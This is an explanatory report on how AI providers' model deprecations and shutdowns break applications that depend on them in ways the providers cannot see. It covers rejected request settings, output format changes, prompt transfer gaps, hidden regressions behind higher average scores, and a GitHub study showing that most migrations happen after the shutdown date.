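# Finding unmapped user dependencies before deploying or withdrawing frontier AI models

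## What an unmapped dependency is and why providers cannot see it

An application for identifying dog breeds began to answer "Golden Retriever" to every request after a company shut down the AI model it used. The application's code caught the resulting error and returned a fixed answer instead, so users got a wrong breed and no warning. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) reports the case from a study of how programmers on GitHub, the code-hosting site, replace retired models.

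The application depended on the model. A dependency is a use of a model that would fail or get worse if the model, or one of its behaviours, changed or disappeared. An unmapped dependency is one that the people deciding on the change do not know about. Usually those people work for the provider, the company that runs the model and decides when to release, change or retire it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The programmers of the breed application may have known which model they were calling, but the provider had an account and a stream of requests, and could hardly have guessed from these that the feature would fail in this way.

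Sometimes the dependent party does not know about the dependency either. Google keeps its own code in a single repository and has a graph of its dependencies, yet its handbook *Software Engineering at Google* warns that some teams may not realise they depend on a system due for removal. The handbook limits its advice on removing systems to cases where the owner can see how others use them, which a model provider selling to outsiders mostly cannot. Providers also face this problem often, because commercial models usually last six to twelve months, down from eighteen to twenty-four, according to trackers Kim cites.

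### From the provider to the person who relies on the model

The more intermediaries there are between a provider and the people who rely on its model, the less the provider can observe. The most direct case is a chat product such as ChatGPT, where the provider runs both the app and the model. It can observe the account, the chosen model, the number of messages and the conversations themselves. It cannot observe what the user does with an answer afterwards, or whether another model would have served as well. OpenAI (2026) wrote that it learned more about people's daily use of GPT-4o after removing the model from ChatGPT and then restoring it.

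Other software reaches a model through an API (application programming interface), a channel over which a program sends text and gets an answer back. Each request carries the model's name and an API key, a string that identifies the account. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page recommends the Claude Console, where customers can export a record of their own use, broken down by key and model. The export shows which key still calls an old model, but the customer then has to work out which application holds that key.

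The provider may also have the text of prompts and responses. OpenAI's logs for detecting abuse can include both, and it keeps these logs for up to 30 days by default. In principle, its staff could infer a good deal about purpose from this text. But a request to extract the dates from a letter looks much the same whether the dates end up in a hobbyist's spreadsheet or a law firm's calendar of deadlines, and a job that runs once a quarter may have left nothing in a 30-day log. The account also doesn't always lead to the right person. Kim found cases in which the provider's retirement email went to a contractor who had created the key, while the people running the application learned of the retirement from a 404 ("not found") error.

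Many companies buy access from a cloud reseller instead. Amazon Bedrock, for example, offers models from several providers through an Amazon account. According to AWS's *Data retention* page, Bedrock does not currently share customers' content with model providers. In June 2026, however, using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock meant sharing data with Anthropic. Security researcher Chris Farris, quoted in InfoQ (2026), objected that this removed the whole value of Bedrock as neutral ground between companies and providers. Providers therefore know little about their users partly because those users pay for that separation.

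Resale also complicates retirement warnings. Anthropic emails customers with active deployments on its own API but tells users of cloud platforms to check the dates themselves. Bedrock sets its own retirement schedule for Claude models. DigitalOcean, another cloud company, emails its customers 14 days before it retires a model, though it may adjust that period to fit the schedules of providers such as Anthropic and OpenAI.

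A supplier's product can add a further step between the provider and the people who depend on its model. Make, a company whose customers assemble automated workflows from ready-made modules, offers modules that call Claude. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned those customers that workflows using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date. When a supplier pays for a model through its own account, the provider sees one large customer, but not the supplier's customers or their customers in turn, some of whom may not know that the product contains a model.

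Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* for November 2026 describe an optional label that resellers, and applications serving many customers, can use to attach an anonymised ID for each end user. The label is meant to let Google act against one abusive user without cutting off a whole project, which suggests that without it Google often cannot tell those users apart. Even with the label, Google does not learn who they are or what they need the model for.

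### Names, notice and shutdown

An application requests a model by name, and the type of name determines how changes to the model affect the application. A pinned snapshot is a dated version, such as gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07, that an application specifies to keep its model from changing. An alias is a general name that the provider can point to a newer version. Google pointed its alias gemini-flash-latest to one model in January 2026 and to another in May, so any application using that name switched models without any change to its code. Pinning prevents this, but the application stops working when the provider withdraws the snapshot.

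The difference is easy to get wrong, because some aliases keep pointing to the same snapshot. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer asked whether switching from the dated gpt-5-mini snapshot to the plain name gpt-5-mini would safely prepare for the snapshot's shutdown. Another user replied that the plain name pointed to the same dated model.

Deprecation is the announcement that a provider will shut a model down on a later date. Shutdown is the date from which requests to the model fail, and the notice period is the time between the two. Withdrawal means removing a model from use for any reason, with or without notice. OpenAI and Anthropic publish minimum notice periods. The terms in the table for Google's Gemini API follow Kim's summary.

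| Provider | Notice before shutdown | Requests after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months for generally available models; at least three for specialised variants and image models; as little as two weeks for previews | Fail |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | Fail with a 404 error |
| Google (Gemini API) | An "earliest" shutdown date for generally available models; at least two weeks for previews | Fail, or go automatically to another model |

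In practice the notice can be shorter than these figures. OpenAI reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. In October 2026 it gave three months' notice that GPT-4o would leave the API in January 2027, and it listed no reason for the shorter period. At least one user complained on OpenAI's forum that the required notice was missing. Google gave 11 days' notice for Gemini 3 Pro Preview in early 2026. Anthropic keeps close to its minimum, with exactly 60 days for Claude Opus 4.5, but it also publishes a date before which it will not retire each active model, so customers can plan much earlier.

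On 18 September 2026, Google wrote that its Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay available until further notice. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements, shows that Google deprecated Gemini 2.5 Pro on 2 November and from 1 December sent all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Such rerouting spares many applications an outage, but it also makes the change harder to notice, because answers still arrive under the old name from a model that the application's programmers may never have tested.

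Releasing a new model is often the first step in withdrawing an old one. Anthropic says it retires models to secure capacity for new releases. Google Cloud, which offers Gemini models under a separate schedule from the Gemini API, announces a stable model's retirement date once the next stable version is out. A model can be withdrawn soon after its release. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October 2026 as its most capable model, released Gemini 4 Carbon four weeks later, and then announced that all requests for Argon would go to Carbon from 15 December, nine weeks after Argon's release. A team that evaluates a launch only by what the new model adds therefore overlooks the effects of withdrawing the old one.

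A provider can sometimes reverse a bad release by rolling back to the earlier version, but only while it can still run that version. If the new version has been out for some weeks, people will have begun to rely on it too, so rolling back can break those new dependencies.

### Hyrum's law

Software engineers met this problem long before language models. Hyrum Wright, an engineer at Google, noticed that even the simplest change to a widely used code library caused failures in some distant system. His colleague Titus Winters named the rule Hyrum's law. It holds that once an interface has enough users, what its makers promise no longer matters, because, in the words of Google's handbook, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody."

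The handbook's example is the order in which a program reads items out of a hash table, a common way of storing data. Most programmers know not to rely on this order, but some programs come to depend on it because it happens to stay the same for years. Some programming languages now shuffle the order on purpose to prevent this, but other code uses the shuffling as a crude random-number generator and would break if the shuffling were removed. The handbook calls removing a system "the ultimate change" because it takes away every behaviour at once.

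Hyrum's law is a generalisation from experience, and nobody has measured how far it holds for language models, but there is good reason to expect it to apply to them more strongly than to ordinary software. A code library's documentation specifies what each function must return, so its owner can at least tell users which behaviours they may count on. A model's API documentation specifies the format of requests and replies, but not the answer itself, including its length, its warmth, which borderline requests the model refuses, and whether a caveat comes before or after a figure. Providers do publish general accounts of how their models should behave, but these do not commit a model to any particular answer. Most of what people value in a model is therefore behaviour that the documentation does not promise, which is the kind of behaviour Hyrum's law describes.

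A replacement model also changes all of this at once. An engineer who alters one function in a library can search for the programs that call it, but a new model may change every answer slightly, leaving no single altered function to search for. In *Model Deprecation*, the database specialist way0utwest (2026) compared the experience to "a tech upgrade mixed with a staff change."

People can come to rely on details of a model's answers even though the answers vary from one run to the next. The variation probably stops them relying on exact wording, but a program that reads only the first line of each answer will work for as long as the model nearly always puts its verdict there. The program's author may never learn that this placement was specific to one model. Variation may even make such a dependency harder to find, because an occasional odd answer looks normal.

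### Use and reliance

Providers can measure how much a user uses a model by counting requests, but the count doesn't measure how much the user relies on it. Reliance is the harm that losing the model would cause, which depends on the alternatives the user has and on what goes wrong before one of them is working.

Suppose an online shop sends a model two million requests a month to write product descriptions. Any current model can write them well enough, and an employee can switch models in a minute by changing a name in one settings file. A small water utility uses the same model four times a year to convert its laboratory's notes into the fixed format its regulator accepts. The person who wrote the prompt has left, every other model the utility has tried gets some of the units wrong, and a late filing brings a fine. If the provider ranks its customers by volume, the shop will be near the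 top and the utility will be among the abandoned hobby projects.

Real users differ in the same way. *Model Deprecation* reports that two changes of the default model did not disrupt its author's use of Claude at work, but warns that people who have built agents and safeguards around one model may have to rebuild them.

Providers nonetheless use recent activity to decide whom to warn and whom to keep serving. OpenAI emails its deprecation notices to customers who are "actively using" the model. Since July 2026 it has also barred organisations from starting new fine-tuning jobs, which train a model further on a customer's own data, unless they have run a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days. The water utility would count as inactive under a 60-day test for about a month each quarter, and a 60-day notice period could begin and end between two of its filings.

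## How software and work come to rely on one model's behaviour

When a new model replaces an old one, some dependencies break with an error message, which a programmer will usually see after sending the new model a few test requests. Breakage is harder to notice when the new model answers normally but its answer no longer suits the software or person receiving it.

### Requests that the new model rejects

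A request to a model includes settings as well as text, such as temperature, which controls how much answers vary from run to run, and top_p, which does a similar job by limiting the words the model can choose from. Code that set both worked with Claude Sonnet 3.7, but Anthropic warned that it would fail with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which accepts only one of them. Claude Opus 4.7 then rejected any value other than the default, according to the programmer who started the forum thread *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?* Customers moving to GPT-6 must also remove both settings unless they turn off the model's reasoning, which GPT-6 Astra does not allow, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. A programmer who had set the temperature to zero to get steadier answers can clear the error by deleting that setting, but this does not make the answers steady again.

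Applications also rely on tool calls, which are requests from the model for the application to do something, such as look up an order. Programmers sometimes force the model to make one to guarantee a reply their code can process. Anthropic stopped allowing this in Claude Fable 5.1, so even a minor version change can remove a feature. GPT-6 Astra supports tool calls only through OpenAI's newer Responses API, so applications built on the older Chat Completions interface must switch before they can use tool calls with this model.

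An abstraction layer is code between an application and its models that lets programmers swap one model for another. It should absorb changes like these, but it can have dependencies of its own. One such layer, LiteLLM, adjusted settings for OpenAI's reasoning models but identified them by names beginning with "gpt-5". When GPT-6 Astra came out, LiteLLM passed the old settings through unchanged, and OpenAI rejected the requests until LiteLLM's programmers widened the check.

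### Answers that arrive in a different form

Verint, which sells customer-service software, had to replace Claude 3 Haiku in a system that handles 5.3 million chats a month, mostly for call-centre staff who need an answer while a customer waits. In *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe how they chose the replacement. Their checks make a fairly good list of what a business may rely on without having written it down.

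The team started with eleven candidate models that had passed Verint's vetting for privacy, bias, licensing and cost, and checked the format of their output first. The system requires each answer in XML, a text format with labelled tags, including a tag that marks "I don't know". Two open-weight models from OpenAI could not produce this format consistently, so the team dropped them before checking whether their answers were right. Qwen3-32B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had similar trouble until the team added examples of correct output to the prompt.

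Claude 3 Haiku replied "I don't know" to 11.7% of Verint's own test questions, and Qwen3-32B to 3.2%. Verint could accept this difference because Qwen also gave more correct answers, by about 10 percentage points (90% interval from 4 to 16). But if a call centre sends every "I don't know" to a specialist, switching to Qwen would cut that specialist's work to about a quarter of the usual amount.

Answer length differed even more. On a public set of questions, the median answer was about 108 words from Claude 3 Haiku and 18 from Amazon's Nova Pro. The team also searched the answers for stock phrases such as "according to", which Verint does not want its products to use. They eliminated Claude 3.5 Sonnet because it was slower, with a median response time on Verint's questions of 1.9 seconds, compared with 1.1 for the old model.

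Verint needed two models to replace Claude 3 Haiku. It chose Qwen3-32B for most uses, partly because it was cheap and available in every region, and Nova 2 Lite for customers who need to process files.

Safety refusals, which did not come up in Verint's tests, matter to anyone working near a restricted subject. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it had the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer requests that its filters flagged as cybersecurity or biology. LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support* repeats Anthropic's estimate that this would affect under 5% of sessions. The share could be far higher for a company that sells a security scanner. An old prompt can also cause a refusal by itself. According to gentic.news, asking Fable 5 to show its reasoning in the answer could now trigger one.

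Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* describes an option to automatically retry most refused Fable 5.2 requests on Claude Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. A customer who uses this option also depends on the older model, and will be affected when Anthropic retires it.

A change in how a model responds can stop automated work. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra asks for clarification more often than earlier models, which would have made an assumption and carried on. This may be welcome in a chat, but nobody is there to reply when a job runs overnight. OpenAI also notes that Astra favours lists, tables and Markdown. Markdown is a notation for headings and bold type, and it shows up as stray symbols in software that expects plain text. People can also become attached to a model's tone, as users of GPT-4o did.

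Costs are hard to predict from published rates alone, because providers charge by the token, a chunk of text often shorter than a word. The programmer who moved to Opus 4.7 noted that the same input could now use up to 1.35 times as many tokens, so the bill could rise even if the price per token stayed the same. Default settings also affect cost. Unless the request specifies an effort level, Claude Opus 5.5 works at medium effort and Claude Fable 5.2 works at high effort. A program that omits this setting gets no error after the switch, and in Anthropic's words "the change shows up only as different cost, latency, and results."

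### Prompts, fine-tuned models and habits

An application's prompt, the instructions it sends with each request, becomes fitted to one model over time. Programmers add lines to correct the model's mistakes and leave out instructions for what it already does. For example, the line "answer directly without deliberating" usually kept Claude Fable 5.1 from spending tokens on reasoning, but in Anthropic's testing it did not stop Fable 5.2 at medium effort or above. With Fable 5.2, an application that combines this line with a low token limit may reach the limit before the model writes any answer.

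Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, measured what happens when a prompt tuned for one model moves to another. They used an automatic search to find a good prompt for each model, and then defined a transfer gap:

transfer gap = new model's score with the old model's prompt − new model's score with its own best prompt

OpenAI's o3 scored 6.1 percentage points lower on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, with a prompt written for GPT-4o than with a prompt of its own (92.27% versus 98.37%). Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, scored 10.8 points lower with the GPT-4o prompt (68.70% versus 79.47%).

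The gap measures the performance a user misses out on, not the performance lost by switching models. GPT-4o scored 91.10%, so a company that switched from it to o3 without changing the prompt would have scored slightly higher on these problems. A company that switched to Llama to save money would have lost 22 points. Retuning the prompt would have recovered about half of that, and the rest of the loss came from Llama being the weaker model.

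Other experiments found smaller effects. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that moving tuned prompts among eleven models on a test of logical inference lowered accuracy by 1.4% on average, and about 90% of individual answers stayed the same as without the borrowed prompt. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), prompts tuned for one model helped another in 31 of 49 pairings and hurt in 16. *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026) reports an average gain of 3.5 points from a model's own prompt and 1.3 points from another model's. A borrowed prompt therefore tends to be less useful than one tuned for the model, but it doesn't usually do serious harm.

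*A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) examined which parts of a prompt matter most when moving between models, using 128,000 labelled product records at Amazon. The task description carried over reliably, but the parts that enforced an output format or followed one provider's conventions needed rewriting. This fits Verint's experience. The team there tried several ways of adapting the old Claude prompt to Nova 2 Lite and found no clear improvement over leaving it unchanged, while format alone had ruled out two of the candidates.

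Prompts trimmed to save money may work less well on a new model, because the trimming may remove something that model needs. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) describes an experiment that cut the examples in prompts to the minimum each model needed, then tried them on five other models. It reports that longer, more informative examples transferred better. One model's examples, at about 97 tokens, gave an average accuracy of 93.4% on the other five.

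Fine-tuning creates a tighter dependency than a prompt does. It often produces an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that modifies the base model. *Cross-LoRA* describes such adapters as tightly coupled to the base model's design, and proposes a method for transferring them. Customers of commercial models usually cannot try this, because the provider holds both the model and the adapter. When the provider shuts down the base model, the fine-tuned version stops working too. A customer who kept the training data can train a new one, but then has to check its behaviour from the beginning.

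People also adapt to a model, and they record some of what they learn in files, such as the reusable instructions, called skills, that programmers write for AI agents. Anthropic has warned that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can make its output worse. OpenAI recommends checking all such files before switching to GPT-6 Astra, because unclear guidance in one of them may make the model pause.

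Other habits are not recorded in any file. Suppose a bookkeeper has learned that a model misreads dates but copies totals correctly, so she checks every date and no totals. If a new model gets the dates right but occasionally gets a total wrong, her checks will miss the errors, even though the new model may make fewer mistakes overall.

### How a higher score can hide lost tasks

Suppose an old model gets 900 of 1,000 tasks right. Its replacement fails 40 of those 900 but gets 60 of the other 100 right. The score rises from 90% to 92% (900 − 40 + 60 = 920), but 4.4% of the tasks that used to work now fail. Each of these 40 failures is an item-level regression, a task that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

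The change in score is the number of tasks gained minus the number lost. A rise of 20 tasks could come from 20 gains and no losses, or from 100 gains and 80 losses. Someone who sees only the two scores can tell only that between 0% and 8.9% of the previously working tasks have broken.

Gains and losses also affect different people. Users build on what works, so somebody probably relies on the 40 lost tasks, but few people will have built anything on the 60 that the old model got wrong. The upgrade can therefore leave existing users worse off even when the new model is better overall.

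Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured how common this is in OpenAI's models. They put 900 public test questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each, changing only the model's name in the request. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was statistically significant. To check how many such changes chance alone would produce, they shuffled the labels of the old and new answers 1,000 times and reran the analysis. At least 95% of the shuffles produced none.

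| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
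| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every upgrade, including those that raised the average score, made performance reliably worse on some questions. Customers would not have avoided this by skipping GPT-5.5, since going straight from GPT-5.4 to Sol worsened performance on 13.3% of the instruction-following questions.

These percentages probably overstate what an ordinary application would see. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models were sometimes right and sometimes wrong, because a question that every model always answers correctly cannot show a change. An application used only for easy tasks will have fewer regressions. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) tested two pairs of smaller open-weight models on 2,000 questions without this filtering, and found no reliable change on 79% of questions for one pair and 72% for the other. Among the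 questions that left room for change, though, the newer model did worse on 28% and 39%, even as average scores rose by 1.6 and 2.8 points. The newer Llama model got worse at physics and the newer Qwen model at law.

Whether a regression matters can depend on whether a person or a program reads the answer. For the instruction-following test, Xu and Wu scored every answer twice, once strictly and once ignoring small differences of format. GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.9 points worse than GPT-5.5 under strict scoring, but the difference was 0.04 points under loose scoring. A person reading the answers might not have noticed any change, but a program that expected the exact format would have failed more often.

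The effect on cost was uneven in the same data. The average mathematics question used about half as many tokens on GPT-5.5 as on GPT-5.4, while the average instruction-following question used 36% more on Sol than on GPT-5.5.

### Tursio's two forced migrations

Tursio sells a search tool that turns questions in plain English into database queries, using an average of 33 model calls per question. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built the tool on GPT-4-32k in 2023 and then had to move it twice. In June 2024 OpenAI announced that GPT-4-32k would shut down a year later, so Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview. In April 2025 OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down that model too, and Tursio moved to GPT-4.1.

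With the original prompts, GPT-4-32k passed 100% of Tursio's tests, GPT-4.5-preview 97.3% and GPT-4.1 98%. Because the old model passed every test, the suite could detect losses but not gains, so these figures do not show that the newer models were worse overall. The failures showed that Tursio had been relying on GPT-4-32k to fill in things that the prompts left unsaid. For instance, if a user asked how something changed "over time", the results had to be in date order, but GPT-4.1 often left out the instruction to sort them. GPT-4.5-preview sometimes added remarks such as "could not find", which Tursio's software could not interpret.

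OpenAI explained in its advice for GPT-4.1 that the model followed instructions more closely and inferred unstated rules less. This change removed a behaviour that Tursio needed, although most customers would call it an improvement. Tursio rewrote its prompts, some of which grew from a few lines to a page, and GPT-4.1 then passed every test. One of the new prompts contains the instruction "Infer implicit columns." The old model hadn't needed that instruction, so nobody had a reason to write the dependency down until the migration.

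Tursio's first migration took a couple of months. The company has since assembled 110 questions, sorted by difficulty and based on its customers' real queries, and its staff run these on each new model before adjusting any prompts. This has cut the work to a couple of weeks.

### Why ordinary regression tests struggle

A regression test reruns something that used to work to check that it still does. Programmers normally run these tests after every change to their code and expect the same result each time. People have doubted whether the tests suit language models since the early days of commercial APIs. Xu and Wu cite a 2023 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, which found differences between dated versions of ChatGPT's models, and later work by Ma and colleagues on why ordinary regression testing works poorly for such models.

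Comparing an old model with a new one is difficult because a model's answers vary from run to run. If both models get a task right 90% of the time and a programmer runs it once on each, there is a 9% chance (0.9 × 0.1) that the old model will succeed and the new one fail. With a suite of 1,000 such tasks, the programmer would see about 90 apparent regressions even though the two models have the same success rate.

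A single test run can also miss real regressions. Xu and Wu simulated one by picking one answer per model at random from their data. A right answer turned wrong in only 87 of the 202 reliable regressions across all the upgrades, and also on 88 questions that had not reliably got worse. Cacioli found much the same with open-weight models, where a single run missed 42% of the reliable changes and wrongly flagged 25% of the unchanged questions. Repeating the tests solves much of this, but running 500 tests 50 times each takes 25,000 requests for every candidate model.

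Somebody also has to write the tests and decide what counts as a right answer. Nobody has a good count of how many applications have a test set, but probably only a minority do, because even large companies find one expensive. Verint had 51 test questions of its own for a system with millions of chats a month, so it added public ones. Its three human assessors did not always agree. When a model told a customer that the bank would refund missing money within ten days, one assessor marked the answer correct and two marked it incomplete because it left out the 45-day limit for the investigation. The team used another model to grade most answers, but on Verint's own questions the best automatic grader accepted roughly 37% of the wrong answers as correct, and the team had to allow for this in their statistics.

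A test set covers only what its authors thought to include. Verint's style check looked for phrases that had caused trouble before, so a new annoying phrase would have passed. Tests can also miss the effects of wording. *The Wording Effect* (2026) reports that accuracy on the same problems varied by 74.7 percentage points on average between different valid phrasings, so testing one phrasing of each problem is a weak guide to what users will experience. And if programmers keep adjusting a prompt until it passes a fixed set of tests, the prompt may improve only on those tests. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends keeping some tests out of the adjustment process for this reason, and replacing old tests from time to time.

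The provider is in a worse position than any of its customers because it has none of their tests. It can run public benchmarks and its own, and study typical use. In July 2026 Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI wrote that before the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol his team had concentrated on average and median usage, and had missed cases where usage was much higher. His post was about usage quotas, not the quality of answers, but a provider looking at typical figures would miss an unusual customer's broken workflow just as easily. A provider with permission to keep old requests could rerun them on a new model and compare the answers. Nearly all the answers would differ in some way, and usually only the customer could tell which differences mattered.

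## What happens to applications when a model is shut down on schedule

A provider that announces a shutdown months ahead gives its customers time to find their own dependencies and test a replacement. In September 2026 Kim measured how many programmers on GitHub used that time and estimated that 82% of migrations away from a retired model came after the provider had shut it down. The data support a much lower figure for the share of applications that broke.

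### How Kim counted migrations

Programmers on GitHub save each change to their code as a commit, with a short message describing it. Kim searched for commits whose messages combined the name of a retired model or interface with words such as "deprecated", "migrate" or "model_not_found". After removing duplicates and copied projects, Kim had 22,555 commits from 17,703 projects, made between 2024 and September 2026. Kim compared these with the retirement dates published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found 5,139 that appeared to move an application away from a retired model. Of these, 3,933 concerned models that had already shut down, so Kim could tell whether the programmer had acted before or after the shutdown date.

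Keyword searches produce many false matches. A commit that mentions Gemini 2.0 Flash may be moving an application to that model from an older one. Two graduate researchers in Kim's group therefore independently labeled 300 of the matched commits, 50 from before and 50 from after the shutdown date for each provider. They agreed almost perfectly on which commits were genuine migrations (Cohen's kappa of 0.95, where 1 is complete agreement). Only 62% of the commits were. The rest mostly updated documentation or lists of models, switched to the retiring model instead of away from it, or had nothing to do with a retirement.

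False matches were more common among commits made before shutdown, so the raw data understated how often programmers migrated late. In that data, 72% of commits came after shutdown. Kim weighted each group of commits by the share that the two researchers had judged genuine, which raised the figure to 82% (95% interval from 79% to 84%). Of every 100 commits, 72 were late and 28 were early. If 75% of the late ones and 42% of the early ones are genuine, 54 late and 12 early migrations remain, so 82% are late.

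### Late migrations and broken applications

Kim calls a migration reactive if it came after the shutdown date, and the study's abstract equates this with the application having started to fail. But according to the hand labels, only 40% of genuine migrations after shutdown were production repairs, meaning fixes to a live application that had stopped working. Another 45% were planned changes whose messages mentioned no breakage, and 14% only removed a dead name from a list of models. Late repairs to something broken therefore made up about a third of all genuine migrations (40% of the 82% that came after shutdown).

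The true share could be higher, because programmers don't always describe the symptom they are fixing. But some late migrations certainly broke nothing. The application may have had no users, or its programmer may have switched models in time and tidied up the code later. Providers also sometimes leave a model running past its official shutdown date. In April 2025 a programmer asked on OpenAI's forum why gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 was still available seven months after that date.

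Applications that broke often stayed broken for weeks. Only 9% of late migrations happened within a week of the shutdown, 27% within a month and 55% within three months.

Some programmers learned that a model had been retired only when they got an error, even after long notice. In *Open AI model gpt-4-32k-0314 can not be accessed*, a forum thread from June 2025, a programmer posted a 404 error and asked whether OpenAI had removed the model. OpenAI had removed it four days earlier, after giving a year's notice, as much as Tursio had. Another programmer on OpenAI's forum had spent over a hundred dollars on GPT-4.5-preview a couple of weeks before the same code began to fail. They hadn't realised that OpenAI was retiring the model, because it was still on the company's price list.

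In a silent failure, the software hides the error and gives users a wrong or empty result. The two researchers found 14 of these among 180 genuine migrations (8%). Besides the application that called every dog a Golden Retriever, some programs returned an apologetic chat message or an empty result, and others fell back to a demonstration mode. In one project, AI analysis had failed silently in the live product for weeks after Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash. Programmers usually write this kind of code to avoid crashing during a brief outage, but it responds the same way to a permanent shutdown. The 8% is probably an underestimate, since a silent failure that nobody has noticed does not lead to a repair or a commit.

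### What programmers had to change

Most migrations were small, with a median of two files changed, 14 lines added and 6 removed. In 94% of migrations, programmers edited source code and not just settings or documentation, which Kim takes to mean that the model's name was hard-coded (written directly into the program). The name was usually in one file, but 26% of migrations had to change it in three or more, so a programmer could easily have missed one.

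Renaming the model was not always enough, and 7.5% of commits mention changes to settings. Programmers blamed a pinned snapshot (a dated model name) for the failure in only 6 of the 118 genuine migrations where both researchers agreed on this point.

More complex applications needed much larger changes:

| Type of application | Commits | Files changed (median) | Lines added (median) | Share after shutdown (raw) |
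|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | 3,056 | 2 | 6 | 73% |
| Agents and tool calls | 506 | 5 | 63 | 72% |
| Retrieval from documents | 307 | 7 | 155 | 58% |
| Fine-tuned models | 62 | 14 | 693 | 65% |

The figure of 693 lines is uncertain because it is based on 62 commits. In the hand-checked sample, the medians for the three heavier types were between 224 and 411 lines. Programmers with more work to do did not start much earlier, except perhaps those whose applications retrieved documents.

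Line counts also leave out the work of testing, but few of the programmers on GitHub seem to have tested much. Only 4.5% of commit messages mention an evaluation or a regression suite, though 11% of the changes add some kind of check. So most programmers probably saw that the new model responded without finding out which tasks it now got wrong.

Migrations in code that already had an abstraction layer came after shutdown about as often as those in code without one (70% compared with 72%), though only 3% of migrations were in code with a layer. This makes sense, because somebody still has to know that the shutdown date is coming. Migrations with an existing layer added a median of 20 lines across four files, compared with 8 lines across two for those without one, so the medians don't support Kim's conclusion that a layer makes the fix smaller. Applications with layers are probably larger,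 so a fair comparison would have to match them by size.

Experience did not make programmers more punctual either. Kim found 85 projects that had gone through two or more retirements, and the share of late migrations was 73% both the first time and afterwards. With so few projects, the true change could be up to 13 percentage points in either direction. The later fixes did come sooner, at a median of 22 days after shutdown instead of 45. After Kim excluded projects that merely list or route models, the late share was between 80% and 82% at every level of popularity.

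Among migrations with a stated destination, only 8% went to a different provider, and those with reported breakage were no more likely to switch. Kim argues that providers could therefore give longer notice without losing many customers. But the finding also means that a provider loses few customers by giving short notice, while longer notice requires it to keep running the old model on computers it may want for a new one.

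### Whether longer notice helps

After correction, 89% of migrations from Anthropic's models were late, compared with 66% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. The two researchers found breakage in 63% of the genuine migrations that followed an Anthropic shutdown, compared with 29% for Google and 19% for OpenAI. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice of the shutdowns in the study, while OpenAI mostly gave about six months or longer.

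Kim estimated the effect of notice with a logistic regression, which works with odds, here the number of late migrations for each one on time. If 89% are late, the odds are 0.89 ÷ 0.11, or about 8.1. The regression, which leaves out Google because it does not publish when it announced its dates, gave a coefficient of −1.36 on the logarithm of the notice period. In other words:

new odds = old odds × (new notice ÷ old notice)^−1.36

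Suppose 89% of migrations are late with 60 days' notice. On this estimate, tripling the notice to 180 days multiplies the odds of being late by 3^−1.36, or 0.224. That lowers the odds to 1.8, so about 64% of migrations would still be late. With 365 days' notice, the odds would fall to 0.69 and the late share to 41%.

The only retirement in the study with a full year's notice did better than that. In August 2025, OpenAI announced that it would close the Assistants API, an interface for building chatbots that keep track of a conversation. OpenAI's *Changelog* confirms that it shut down on 26 August 2026. Only 14% of the 217 matched commits were late, compared with the predicted 41%.

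But the Assistants API was an unusual case. Because it was an interface, not a model, programmers had to rewrite code instead of changing a model name, and Kim suggests that this may have encouraged them to plan. They also had more than a year's warning. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company said in March 2025 that it planned to close the interface in 2026.

The 14% is also an early count, because Kim's search ended in September 2026, about a month after the shutdown. Across the study, only 27% of late migrations came within a month of a shutdown. If the Assistants API follows the same pattern, the roughly 30 late commits would eventually grow to about 110, and the late share would rise to more than a third. This rough projection is close to what the regression predicts.

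The other retirements give much less support for a strong effect. Four of OpenAI's had between 179 and 183 days' notice, and their late shares ranged from 59% for GPT-4 Turbo Preview to 97% for GPT-4 Vision Preview. Pooling Kim's raw figures gives about 81% late for these four and about 85% for four Anthropic models with 60 to 62 days' notice. That roughly 4-point gap is far smaller than the 25 points the regression implies, though the real gap may be somewhat wider because two of the Anthropic models were shut down in the summer of 2026, leaving less time for late migrations to accumulate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 114 days' notice, the longest of the Anthropic models Kim lists, and 98% of its migrations were late.

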